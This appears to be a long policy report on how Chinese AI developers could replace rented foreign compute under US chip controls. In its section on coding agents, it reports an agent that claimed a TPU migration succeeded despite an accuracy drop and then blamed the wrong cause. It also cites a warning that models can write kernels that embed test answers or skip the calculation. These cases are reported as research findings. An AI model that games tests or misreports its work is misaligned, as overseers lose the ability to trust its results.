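The Shenzhen team's work on DeepSeek-V4-Pro was post-training, which teaches an already capable model to follow instructions or do particular tasks. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reports that the team used at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. The Chinese technology outlet 快科技 (2026) reports that the team needed one month to get the training running stably, and that the run passed 1,500 steps without a numerical failure. At the final speed of 27 seconds per step, 1,500 steps take only about 11 hours, though the outlet also describes several days of continuous training without a breakdown.

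The best-documented port of a model of this size took one month, but most developers would probably need longer. The team included Huawei engineers and started from a publicly available training set-up for Ascend. It also had more than 1,000 Ascend chips to test on from the beginning, which a developer that had just lost its Nvidia chips might not have.

Pre-training, the much longer stage in which a model learns general patterns from huge amounts of data, is the harder test. In June, Shen reported that none of China's top models was known to have been pre-trained on domestic chips. China Telecom has since pre-trained a model with 285 billion parameters, Xing4.1-Preview, on 8,192 Ascend 910C chips. In November it ranked third for coding and joint third for tasks that involve acting over many steps on SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark, according to 量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026).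 It scored ten points higher for coding than a July version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

This is strong evidence that developers can pre-train a competitive model on Chinese chips. It is much weaker evidence of how fast a developer could switch to them, because China Telecom's earlier models, the largest with more than a trillion parameters, already relied on Ascend and MindSpore. The company also chose the new model's structure with the chip in mind. Its engineers still had to change how they divided the work. In a test with 1,024 processors, training ran about 14.5% faster after they replaced the usual method, in which groups of chips handle successive layers of the model. They also reserved parts of each machine's CPU for the training job, because a delay on one machine can hold up the others.

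DeepSeek may soon provide a better test of switching. It reportedly plans to make the Ascend 950 the main hardware for training its next model, V5, in 2027 (Li, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, 2026). The plan became public through a Chinese financial outlet citing industry sources (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). If it succeeds, a leading laboratory will have gone in about a year from running its models on Ascend chips to training one on them from scratch. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2028, or even 2027.

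A developer that switches to slower chips needs more of them, even if its software is ported perfectly. García Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, puts the performance of Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590 at 55% to 75% below that of an H100, so replacing each H100 would take roughly two to four of them.

### What coding agents can do

AI coding agents, which write, run and correct programs with little supervision, could shorten all of this work. Google used a group of agents to move production models from TensorFlow to JAX, both its own programming frameworks, 6.4 to 8 times faster than engineers could by hand. *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents* (Sun, Uchôa and Assunção, 2026) cites that result and tests the harder step of changing chips. The researchers asked Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, to move ten research projects from Nvidia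 chips to Google's TPUs.

Eight of the ten migrations met the researchers' standard, meaning the project's main result still held or at least matched a run on Nvidia chips. The agent typically worked on each project for less than two hours, and its use of the model cost $2 to $23. People had to step in 2.4 times per project on average. Of 70 attempts to run the migrated programs, 53 failed, and 26 of those failures produced no error message. Many of these only made a program slow, for example because it kept recompiling itself.

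A more serious case arose when the agent moved a project to four TPUs. Training programs often limit the size of each update to the model, a step called clipping. On the Nvidia chip, the program clipped one update calculated from 32 examples. On the TPUs, an old library clipped four separate updates, each from eight examples, before averaging them. The program ran to the end and the agent reported success, but the model's accuracy had fallen from 86.53% to 84.89%, more than the 0.9-point advantage the original project had over an older method. When the researchers asked about the drop, the agent blamed the TPU's number format. That explanation was wrong, because a run on a single TPU with the same format matched the Nvidia result.

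These projects were small enough to fit on one chip, and TPUs have good public documentation. Agents have much less Ascend code to learn from. *Beyond Scaling* (2026) tested agents on 53 Ascend kernels with 20 test cases each. An agent designed for CUDA passed 14.7% of the cases with GLM-5.2 and 9.1% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and completed none of the kernels. A system that collected and reused experience from Ascend chips passed about 85% and 74% with the same two models. On Nvidia chips, the kernel-writing systems that *LLM4LLM* (2026) compares pass between 81% and 100% of a standard set of tests. The tests differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that agents lose much of their skill on an unfamiliar chip and can recover most of it. Both models are Chinese, so US chip controls would not deprive Chinese developers of this help.

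The Shenzhen team also used an agent to rewrite slow Ascend kernels. A mathematical solver helped by choosing how to split the data into pieces small enough for the chip's local memory. This was one of several changes that raised MFU to 34.22%.

### The checking that remains

Passing tests does not prove that a kernel is correct. *LLM4LLM* warns that models can write kernels that contain the expected test answers or skip the calculation, unless the test system checks for such tricks. Many projects have no tests, and only seven of the 148 that Sun and colleagues collected contained any written by their own developers. Automatic alarms help, but people still have to interpret them. The agent stopped and asked for a decision when the migrated programs' early results differed too much from the Nvidia results. Six of its seven stops were false alarms.

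The reliable check is to run the same job on the old and new chips and compare the results throughout. The test needs to run at full scale, since the four-TPU error did not occur on one TPU. Renting 1,000 H100s for a week costs about $460,000 at October's price of $2.74 per chip-hour, far more than the agent's bill for writing the code. A developer with thousands of chips would also need to test for faults that appear only after days of running.

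Agents therefore reduce recovery time by less than they speed up programming. In the earlier example, porting took four months. If engineers spent two of those months writing code and an agent did that part eight times faster, porting would take two and a quarter months. This would shorten recovery if each step had to wait for the one before. If the developer could do all the steps at once, recovery would take just as long, because new chips would still take six months to arrive. Scarce hardware already limits some Chinese developers. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that the founder of MiniMax gave the company's latest model 50 out of 100 and blamed limited computing power.

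Agents may matter more before a cut-off than after it. A second version of the software for Ascend has to be repaired and checked after every update, and many developers with good access to Nvidia chips have had little reason to pay for that. Agents that make repairs cheaper also make a second version a more attractive precaution. A developer that waits until it has lost its Nvidia chips can no longer produce new results to compare the port against, which is the easiest way to check it. Chinese companies that rent abroad can still use the weeks before 17 February to record reference runs, with the loss at each step and samples of the model's intermediate calculations. After that, they could make smaller comparisons on Nvidia chips already in China, or in a foreign data centre that stays below the 12 million TPP threshold.

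## How long past migrations took, planned and forced

The earlier example of a user's recovery used invented durations. Some companies and governments have published the dates of real moves, which offer a rough check. None of these moves involved AI chips, so they are little help on porting. They are more useful on contracts, data, hardware deliveries and the order in which an organisation gets its systems back.

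### Planned moves

Netflix began moving from its own data centres to AWS in August 2008, after a corrupted database stopped it from shipping DVDs for three days. By its own account, Netflix had moved all its customer-facing services before 2015. Billing and the handling of customer and employee data came last. The company shut the last data centre behind its streaming service in early January 2016, almost seven and a half years after it started. It still ran its DVD business from a data centre (Fortune, 2016).

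Netflix's engineers write that copying every system to AWS unchanged would have been easiest. They rebuilt almost all of them instead, because a copy would have kept the old weaknesses. They split one large program into hundreds of small services while viewing grew about a thousandfold. Netflix spent the seven years rebuilding its systems during fast growth and with no deadline, so a company that only needed to move its existing systems could finish much sooner.

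Dropbox moved in the opposite direction, taking its users' files off AWS and into its own data centres, where it had always kept its web servers and its index of files. *Scaling to exabytes and beyond* (Gupta, 2016) gives the dates. The replacement became a major project in the summer of 2013. Dropbox first served files solely from its own machines on 27 February 2015, and on 30 April it began adding servers at three sites as fast as it could. By 7 October it served 90% of its data itself, three weeks ahead of its target. The total was about 500 petabytes.

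Dropbox spent roughly 20 of these 27 months writing and testing the storage software, since it knew of no open-source system proven at that scale. The main move then took just over five months. At the network's peak speed of half a terabit per second, copying 450 petabytes would take 83 days, so network speed was not the only constraint. Gupta recalls that the number of hardware racks that fit in the loading dock at one time also limited the team. The company later reported that the move had cut its operating costs by $75 million, according to Built In's *How Dropbox Optimized Its Storage System After Ditching AWS*.

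37signals, a small software company that makes the project management tool Basecamp and the email service HEY, took longer to get out of its AWS contracts than to move its software. It began leaving AWS in 2022 and moved seven applications to its own servers in about six months, finishing in the summer of 2023. The work went quickly partly because the company had already put its applications in containers when it moved to the cloud. The new servers cost $700,000, according to Hansson (2024), *Our cloud-exit savings will now top ten million over five years*. But the company had committed to pay AWS for computing until the end of 2023, and for file storage under a four-year contract that began in 2021.

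That contract ran until 30 June 2025, so that became the date for moving the files. The replacement storage was already installed in March 2025 (Hansson, 2025, *It's five grand a day to miss our S3 exit*). The files thus stayed on AWS for almost two years after the applications left.

37signals' *Moving Mountains of Data off S3* describes moving about 5 petabytes of data in five billion files. AWS gave the company 90 days for the free exit instead of its usual 60. The copy took less than 10 days on a line of 100 gigabits per second, against 4.6 days at full speed. The Stack reports that AWS waived a $250,000 bill for the transfer, which is 5 petabytes at 5 cents per gigabyte. A 37signals engineer found that checking whether every file had arrived was as demanding as copying them. Listing the contents of a storage area that large can take days. During the move, the applications saved new files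 to both the old and the new storage, and customers had no downtime.

Larger amounts of data have moved at similar speeds. According to AWS, the London Stock Exchange Group copied 30 petabytes of market data into AWS storage in under three months, which works out to an average of at least 31 gigabits per second. The transfer involved only data, and a financial firm's trading and account systems are much harder to move.

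Public administrations also tend to move in parts. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein is replacing Microsoft's products with open-source software. In 2025 it moved about 40,000 mailboxes in roughly six months. Replacing the office software took longer, because some departments use specialist programs that work only with Microsoft's office software.

### Forced moves

Parler, a social network with more than 15 million users that was popular with American conservatives, lost its host almost without notice. Amazon removed it from AWS on 11 January 2021, days after the riot at the US Capitol, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Dead end for Parler*. Amazon said Parler had failed to remove violent posts. Apple and Google also dropped its app from their stores.

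About a week after Amazon cut it off, Parler put up a page of messages so simple that a single laptop could have hosted it (The New York Times, 2021). The site had little more than that on 21 January, when a judge refused to order Amazon to restore it (Rosenblatt, 2021, *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back*). Users could log in again on 15 February, five weeks after the cut-off. Even then the service was very slow, accepted no new members and seemed not to work on phones (WHYY, *After weeks of being offline, Parler finds a new web host*). Posts from before the cut-off no longer seemed to be available (CNN, *Parler comes back online 1 month after going dark*).

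Much of the delay came from finding suppliers. Several hosting companies turned Parler down because they feared bad publicity or cyberattacks. Parler ended up with SkySilk, a small provider near Los Angeles, and used a Russian firm for protection against attacks and a Seattle firm to register its web address. Parler needed only ordinary servers, and no law stopped any host from accepting it, whereas a developer that needs thousands of AI chips from a supplier outside US control has far fewer options.

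Russian customers of American cloud companies had much more time to prepare. By 10 March 2022, two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Amazon and Microsoft had stopped taking new Russian cloud customers but were still serving existing ones. An analyst quoted by Haider and Modrich (2022) thought a complete shutdown was "a matter of when and not if". Some customers acted immediately. Requests to one Russian provider tripled within a week, according to RUSSOFT's *Russian Companies Massively Switch to Russian Cloud Services* (2022).

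Many other Russian users were in no hurry to switch, according to The Record's *Russians will no longer be able to access Microsoft cloud services* (March 2024). In December 2023 the European Union had ordered companies to stop supplying certain business software to Russia by 20 March 2024, and Microsoft told its customers to expect a shutdown that day. Microsoft then postponed the shutdown. It began disconnecting corporate customers on the evening of 16 May, eight weeks after the legal deadline and 26 months after the first restrictions, as The Moscow Times' *Microsoft Blocks Russian Corporate Clients From Cloud Services, Vendor Says* (2024) reports.

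The 17 February deadline in the November rule could slip in a similar way. Not every provider in Russia gave notice. The software company Oracle left more abruptly, and customers who had prepaid for licences ended up in court with distributors. A Chinese developer that has prepaid for several years of compute in Malaysia could face the same problem, and would have less money to replace that compute until a court or a settlement returned the prepayment.

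### The long tail in Russia

The Russian government had also ordered operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and airports, to replace foreign software by 1 January 2025. Four months before the deadline, an executive at the state telecoms company Rostelecom told TASS (2024) that 30–40% had not been replaced and that some old systems would be phased out only over the next three to four years. The government has since moved the deadline to 1 January 2028. It can extend it to December 2030 for objective reasons, according to www1.ru's *Russian Companies Must Switch to Domestic Software by 2028* (2025). Large banks had asked for time until 2027 because no Russian product matched those of SAP and Oracle.

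More than four years after the first restrictions, many companies still depend on foreign products. The Russian database vendor Postgres Professional surveyed more than 300 company representatives about the databases they use for analytics. ComNews (2026) reports that 59% used foreign products for some tasks, 21% used them everywhere, and only 20% relied entirely on Russian or open-source software. The vendor sells a replacement, so it has an interest in the subject, but its product manager cautioned that the 80% using foreign products includes companies that are still migrating. She said a customer has to check compatibility, rewrite queries, confirm that the new system is fast enough and keep the business running during the move. Companies therefore move one task at a time and run both systems for a while.

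A survey by Russia's Association of Managers, reported by Izvestia (2026), found a similar worry about infrastructure software. For a quarter of companies, the main obstacles were the risk of stopping the business and the difficulty of connecting new software to old systems. Companies also cited staff shortages and the cost of migration.

Russian companies bought 74.6 billion roubles' worth of foreign IT services (roughly $890 million) in the second quarter of 2026, nearly a third more than in the first, according to central bank figures cited by CNews (2026). CNews attributes the growth partly to the popularity of AI and a shortage of suitable equipment inside Russia. So when domestic capacity is short, some users who have already left foreign suppliers go back to them if they can.

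Russia's delay of more than four years is a poor guide to how long a customer cut off from rented compute needs to recover, because most of it concerns software that companies had installed on their own machines. That software keeps running after the vendor leaves, though without updates or support, and some Russian buyers also obtain banned products through intermediaries in other countries. These companies can therefore put off a move for years. Microsoft's cloud customers in Russia lost access in May 2024. A developer renting chips is like those cloud customers, whereas one with smuggled or licensed H200s in its own building is closer to the Russian firms with old databases.

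### Cut-offs that end without a move

Some customers that lose a service recover because the old supplier restores it. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara turned to an Indian company for email and went to court, and Microsoft restored its services about a week after the cut-off. The case is evidence of how quickly a company can find a substitute for email, but not of how long Nayara would have needed to replace all its Microsoft services. A compute customer whose provider later obtained a licence would also recover without moving.

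Physical damage can also force a move. *Sovereign 2.0* (Stark and Wilkie, 2026) describes drone strikes in 2026 that damaged AWS sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain and badly impaired two groups of data centres in the Emirates. Many cloud customers prepare for the failure of one such group, but few are ready to leave a whole region. Stark and Wilkie argue that recovery then depends as much on authority as on engineering, since someone has to approve sending data across a border or starting up capacity elsewhere. Such a customer can still move to another AWS region and keep the same software, whereas a legal cut-off may close every region of the same provider to it.

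### Planned and forced moves compared

| Case | Scale | First useful part | Whole move | What took longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix, August 2008 to January 2016 | Entire streaming business | Customer-facing services, before 2015 | Almost 7.5 years | Rebuilding its systems, with billing last |
| Dropbox, summer 2013 to October 2015 | About 500 petabytes | First files after about 20 months | 90% after about 27 months | Writing and testing storage software |
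| 37signals, 2022 to mid-2025 | Seven applications and 5 petabytes of files | Applications in about six months | About three years | Waiting for the storage contract to end |
| London Stock Exchange Group | 30 petabytes of market data | – | Under three months | Copying (data only) |
| Schleswig-Holstein, from 2024 | 40,000 mailboxes, plus office software | Email in about six months | Unfinished at the end of 2025 | Specialist programs tied to Microsoft |
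| Parler, from January 2021 | More than 15 million users | Simple page after a week, login after five weeks | Still incomplete after five weeks | Finding willing suppliers |
| Russian companies, from March 2022 | Much of the country's business software | Varied by company | Unfinished after more than four years | Old systems built around foreign products |
| Nayara Energy, July 2025 | Email and office services | Substitute email within days | Microsoft restored service after about a week | No full move took place |

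In the planned migrations, moving a self-contained part usually took three to six months, and moving the whole organisation took two to seven and a half years. Copying data took from less than 10 days for 5 petabytes to five months for 500 petabytes. In the forced migrations, users had some basic service again within days or weeks, but Parler still lacked important functions after five weeks, and Russian companies have yet to finish. This contrast rests on very few cases, and it partly reflects different goals, since Parler needed to get any service online while Netflix wanted a better system than the one it had.

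The time a planned migration takes is different from the time a company would be without service if it lost its supplier. Netflix ran its old and new systems side by side for years. Dropbox kept extra backups for six months after it considered its own storage ready, and 37signals stopped saving files to AWS only after repeated checks. A company that loses its supplier has no such overlap. It might be without service for far less time than Netflix spent migrating, but the outage would disrupt its work every day.

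Forced movers can also skip some of the work. A company in a hurry would copy its systems unchanged, which Netflix chose not to do, and improve them later. It would not wait two years for a storage contract to end. It is more likely to be limited by how much capacity it can get from willing suppliers, as Dropbox was at its loading dock and Parler was when it called hosting companies.

In the earlier worked example, a user lost compute worth $70 million a month and got half of it back, all at once, after six months. Suppose it instead got 30% back after one month, perhaps by moving its most valuable work to a small number of chips, and reached the same 50% after six. It would lose $70 million in the first month and $49 million in each of the next five, or $315 million instead of $420 million. This would cut the two-year total from $1,050 million to $945 million, but the $630 million lost over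 the remaining 18 months would not change.

### Migrations that nobody publishes

Almost every planned move in the table was described by an organisation that was pleased with the result. Hansson has campaigned for companies to leave the cloud, AWS wrote about the stock exchange to attract customers, and Netflix and Dropbox were showing engineers what they could do. Companies that abandon long, expensive migrations have little reason to write about them. The published times are therefore probably shorter than those of typical companies with similar systems.

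In December 2024 an executive at Moscow's Sheremetyevo Airport described a meeting at Russia's digital ministry about the coming deadline for switching to domestic software. Five of the 25 companies there reported that they had fully complied (www1.ru, *Russian State-Owned Companies Struggle to Comply with Presidential Decree*, 2024). If only those five had published their experience, the deadline would have looked easy to meet. The true share could be even lower, because the 25 were not a random sample and companies have a motive to tell a ministry that they have complied. Other estimates put the share at 15–20% of critical infrastructure operators.

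Evidence on forced moves also has a selection problem. Newspapers followed Parler because it was famous, and it survived partly because a wealthy backer, Rebekah Mercer, paid for its return. A start-up that lost its host and closed would hardly appear in the news. Parler's five weeks is therefore better treated as the time a well-funded company needed with ordinary servers than as a typical time.

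Governments set migration deadlines on equally thin evidence. Under the proposed EU Cloud and AI Development Act, a public body that finds its cloud provider too risky would have twelve months to move. Ruohonen, Stark and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Sovereignty as a Quality Attribute for Software Architectures*, consider the time a migration takes "difficult, if not impossible, to robustly assess". They compare the difficulty of different moves by multiplying the share of a system's parts in one cloud by the strength of the lock-in, rated from 0 to 1. But they rate lock-in to American clouds above 0.9 based on observers' remarks, not measured migrations. Twelve months would have been enough for Schleswig-Holstein's email or 37signals' seven applications, but not for Dropbox, even though it had money, skilled engineers and no shortage of hardware to buy.

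## How much replacement compute exists outside US control

Dropbox could buy as many servers as it could unload, but a Chinese developer that has to give up Nvidia chips needs Chinese ones, which are already scarce. It will compete for them with every other customer that loses rented compute, so its recovery may depend more on the output of China's chip factories than on its own engineers.

### How many chips China makes

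Huawei makes most of China's AI chips. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates in *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. The gap in computing power is much wider because Nvidia's chips are far faster. Measured in H100-equivalents (a chip's peak speed divided by that of an H100), Huawei will make 880,000 in 2026 and Nvidia 23 million, so Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's.

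Epoch AI reached 1.5 million by asking how many chips each source of memory could support. The last column below applies its speed figures to each group of chips:

| Huawei chip | Units in 2026 | Source of the memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | about 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign memory, stockpiled or smuggled | about 330,000 |
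| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | about 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | about 40,000 |

More than 40% of the compute Huawei makes this year depends on foreign memory that it may not be able to get again. The smuggling figures are speculative because Epoch AI inferred them from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory. The total agrees with a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips.

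For the other designers, the best count comes from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology. It adds up sales to roughly the end of 2025 from company reports and Epoch AI's data:

| Designer | Chips sold | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei (910B) | 600,000 | 202,000 | 0.34 |
| Huawei (910C) | 650,000 | 499,000 | 0.77 |
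| Alibaba (T-Head) | 470,000 | 70,500 | 0.15 |
| Baidu (Kunlunxin) | 200,000 | 25,800 | 0.13 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 | 0.26 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 | 0.17 |
| Five smaller firms | 195,000 | 36,700 | 0.19 |

Together these chips amount to about 904,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei's share is 77%, close to the 80% that Epoch AI assumes. If Huawei also accounts for 80% of Chinese designers' output in 2026, the total for that year is about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

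The consultancy Futurum is more optimistic. Its report *Escape Velocity* forecasts that China's AI processors will stop depending on foreign suppliers in 2027 or 2028, and notes that Huawei's revenue from them grew almost fourteenfold in nine quarters, to $4.73 billion at the end of 2025. But much of that revenue came from chips with foreign parts, so it is a weak guide to future output. Futurum's database lists both SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and Taiwan's TSMC as makers of the processor in Huawei's 910C.

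### How the chips compare with Nvidia's

García Herrero's claim that Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590 perform 55% to 75% below an H100 is roughly right. The 950DT peaks at about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second and the H100 at 1,979 trillion, so the 950DT is 49% slower, which is slightly better than García Herrero claims. ChinaTalk's figures imply that the average Cambricon chip is 74% slower, although that average includes models older than the Siyuan 590.

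How much of this compute can replace US chips also depends on the kind of work. Huawei's older 910C is only 23% slower than an H100 on 16-bit numbers, but it doesn't support 8-bit floating point, which doubles the H100's speed. A developer who uses that format on the H100 would find the 910C 62% slower. The 950DT reads its memory about as fast as an H100, which matters more than calculation speed when a model generates an answer.

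Comparing Huawei's chips with the H100 understates Nvidia's lead, because the H100 first shipped in 2022 and many Chinese customers rent newer chips. Nvidia's B300 can perform 13,500 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, compared with 2,000 trillion for Huawei's Ascend 950, so a customer that loses one B300 would need almost seven Ascends to match its peak speed. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to be about 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's by next year. Huawei's immature software widens these gaps in practice.

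### What limits production

Export controls prevent SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print the patterns on chips. Epoch AI expects this to limit SMIC to about 5-nanometre-class processes until at least the end of the decade. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. García Herrero notes that AI chip designers must also compete with phone and car chipmakers for SMIC's limited capacity.

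Large chips also suffer more from manufacturing defects. If defects fall at random with density D, the share of working chips (the yield) is roughly

yield = e^(−D × A)

where A is the chip's area. Epoch AI gives an illustration in which 70% of Huawei's phone processors, at 137 square millimetres each, work. At the same defect density, only 12% of chips measuring 800 square millimetres would. Each 910C contains two processor dies of about 665 square millimetres, and the formula gives a yield of 18% for that size. Huawei cut the dies in the Ascend 950 to about 400 square millimetres, which would raise the yield to 35%. The same wafer would then provide twice as much working silicon. Huawei and SMIC do not publish their actual yields.

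Huawei's roadmap for its next chips does not remove this limit. Huawei plans to launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). It aims to double performance with the 960 generation, but Epoch AI expects SMIC to make these chips on the same process as the 950, so most of the gain must come from putting more silicon in each chip. SMIC would then need to process more wafers to make the same number of chips. According to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026), Huawei has brought the training version forward by three quarters but admits that supply cannot keep up with demand.

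High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly, is the tightest limit for now. Chinese firms accumulated about 13 million stacks of HBM before US controls on it took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share of that stockpile this year. Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, it could make around 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output.

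SemiAnalysis expects CXMT, the main Chinese supplier, to start 30,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Turning a new memory wafer into a finished Ascend takes about five months, so a wafer started on 17 February, the deadline for existing data centres, would reach a customer no earlier than mid-July.

Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be 14 to 20 times Huawei's output today, but still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

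Electricity is probably the weakest of these limits in China. Replacing 1 million H100s would take about 2 million Ascend 950s, which might need 3 to 4 gigawatts at the earlier estimate of 1.4 to 2 kilowatts per chip. China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, though much of it was wind and solar. Individual data centres may still wait for a grid connection.

### How long it would take to replace rented compute

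China's existing compute provides a check on these numbers. ChinaTalk counted about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside the country, of which 460,000 were bought legally from foreign companies, 452,000 were smuggled and 904,000 came from Chinese chip designers. It put rented foreign compute at another 1.03 million, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The rental estimate comes from a simulation that combined plausible sizes for known clusters with an allowance for undiscovered ones.

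Parts of this count are uncertain. A single criminal case over smuggled servers raised ChinaTalk's estimate of smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher median of 660,000 for all smuggled compute through 2025. A second ChinaTalk article also reached a total of about 2.8 million, by estimating how much compute Chinese companies need to train and serve their models. Its author had not seen the first result, but the method involved more guesswork.

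The Institute for Progress estimates that rental makes up 23% of China's compute in 2026, while ChinaTalk's figures imply 36%. Most of the difference is probably due to timing. Adding this year's 1.1 million Chinese-made H100-equivalents to the 1.8 million already in the country lowers the 36% to 26%, so the two sources seem to agree on roughly how much China rents.

The time needed to replace this compute is

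months = rented compute lost ÷ (yearly output available to replace it ÷ 12)

It is hard to determine how much output is available, so the table uses three assumptions. If every Chinese AI chip went to customers who had lost rented compute, the supply would be 1.1 million H100-equivalents a year. If Huawei could no longer get foreign memory, it would make about 500,000 at its 2026 rate, and scaling that up for the other designers gives 625,000. If existing customers kept buying as many Chinese chips for other work as they did in 2025, only the increase since then, about 440,000, would be left. This figure assumes that three quarters of Huawei's chips in 2025 were 910Cs and the rest 910Bs.

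| Chinese output available | H100-equivalents a year | Months to replace 600,000 | Months to replace 1.03 million | Months to replace 1.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it, at the 2026 rate | 1.1 million | 7 | 11 | 20 |
| Only chips with Chinese memory | 625,000 | 12 | 20 | 35 |
| Only the increase over 2025 | 440,000 | 16 | 28 | 49 |

Replacing the median estimate of rented compute would take roughly one to two and a half years. The case with Chinese memory should improve during 2027 as CXMT expands. An independent forecast falls in the same range. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites the market research firm IDC, which expected China's AI computing capacity to grow from 1,037 to 2,782 exaflops between the end of 2025 and 2028. An exaflop is a billion billion operations per second, here on 16-bit numbers. That growth equals about 590,000 H100s a year, enough to replace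 the rented compute in 21 months.

These times could be too long, because BIS will license some rental and the rule exempts recommender systems and small users. They could also be too short, because H100-equivalents measure peak speed, and developers will get less of that speed from Ascend chips until they have tuned their software. The calculation also covers only what China rents now. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites a *South China Morning Post* report that rental would reach 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. At this year's rate of production, replacing that much would take two and a half years even if China used every chip it made.

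A national average also hides large differences between companies. Tencent's contract for 15,000 B200s in Japan equals about 34,000 H100s, or 11 days of China's total output at the 2026 rate. If Tencent were first in the queue, it could replace that contract within weeks of placing an order, while a start-up at the back might wait two years. Developers can also buy H200s for use in China, but US licences reportedly cap purchases at 75,000 chips per customer (King, 2026, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*).

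### How Chinese companies responded

The Reuters report that AsiaOne carried on 2 December also describes where spending diverted from Nvidia may go. Tencent may spend more with Enflame, a chipmaker it backs, though Huawei is likely to remain Tencent's largest Chinese supplier. Alibaba plans to spend more on T-Head, its own chip unit. ByteDance will spend more on its own chip designs and keep its existing Chinese suppliers.

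Spending on new designs adds little compute unless a factory can make them. TSMC has suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers since the November rule closed a route that let some of them avoid individual licences. It is steering these designers toward its 28- and 40-nanometre processes, which are several generations too old to make competitive AI chips. More of their designs will therefore go to SMIC, where they will compete with Huawei's for the same production lines.

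The large companies may not try to replace everything they lose. Tencent's president said the rule "sets everyone back in China." Sources told Reuters that AI investment by Chinese cloud providers would slow and that Tencent's total spending would fall next year. Alibaba's chief executive said the company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity.

The start-up Z.AI is already behind schedule on its next flagship model, and Moonshot AI, another start-up, warned that losing foreign compute could stretch the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year. If each release needs the same amount of training, that forecast implies Moonshot expects to keep less than half its compute. Z.AI's delay came well before the February deadline, so it may have happened because new capacity never arrived or because providers stopped serving Chinese customers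 early.

### How lenders responded

Banks reacted within days, because a data centre that cannot get chips cannot earn the money to repay its loan. Bloomberg reported the effect on 25 November, and El Financiero's *¿Se ‘enfría’ el negocio de la IA?* (2026) published its story in Spanish. 中财网's *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资 数百亿贷款骤停* (2026) lists the four affected loans, which add up to about $7.8 billion:

| Borrower | Loan | What happened |
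|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres, owned by Bain Capital | $6.6 billion | Lenders postponed their checks |
| Aolani, a Singapore cloud company | $480 million | Banks asked further questions |
| Digital Halo, backed by Partners Group | $372 million | One bank withdrew |
| A data centre in Thailand | $300 million | A private credit fund withdrew |

One of the four loans makes up 85% of the total, so the freeze is more concentrated than the number of loans suggests. Bloomberg had not reported any cancellations, according to *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026). DayOne, ByteDance's largest data centre supplier, has paused its plan to list its shares in the United States.

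Lenders are also writing the export rules into their contracts. *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026) reports that Citi and JPMorgan added terms on US chip controls to a loan for Bridge before the rule took effect. Lenders increasingly require proof of a US licence before a borrower can draw money to buy chips, according to The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026). Four banks have questioned Zankore, an Indonesian cloud company that secured a $3.1 billion loan in September with backing from Nokia and Nvidia. A lawyer at Reed Smith, quoted in yam News' *美晶片禁令衝擊亞洲數據中心 花旗與大華銀行嚴審放貸* (2026), expects that data centres may have to disclose who actually uses their compute. Banks would then collect information that BIS has struggled to get.

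Chinese banks could replace some of the missing money. García Herrero finds that they provided 12% of the $48 billion in syndicated loans that Southeast Asian data centres have raised since 2023, compared with 31% from banks in the region. But fifteen Chinese banks pledged 64% ($18.9 billion) of a single ByteDance loan that reportedly finances data centres there. Borrowers with Chinese funding would still need a US licence unless they used only Chinese chips.

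### Malaysia's position

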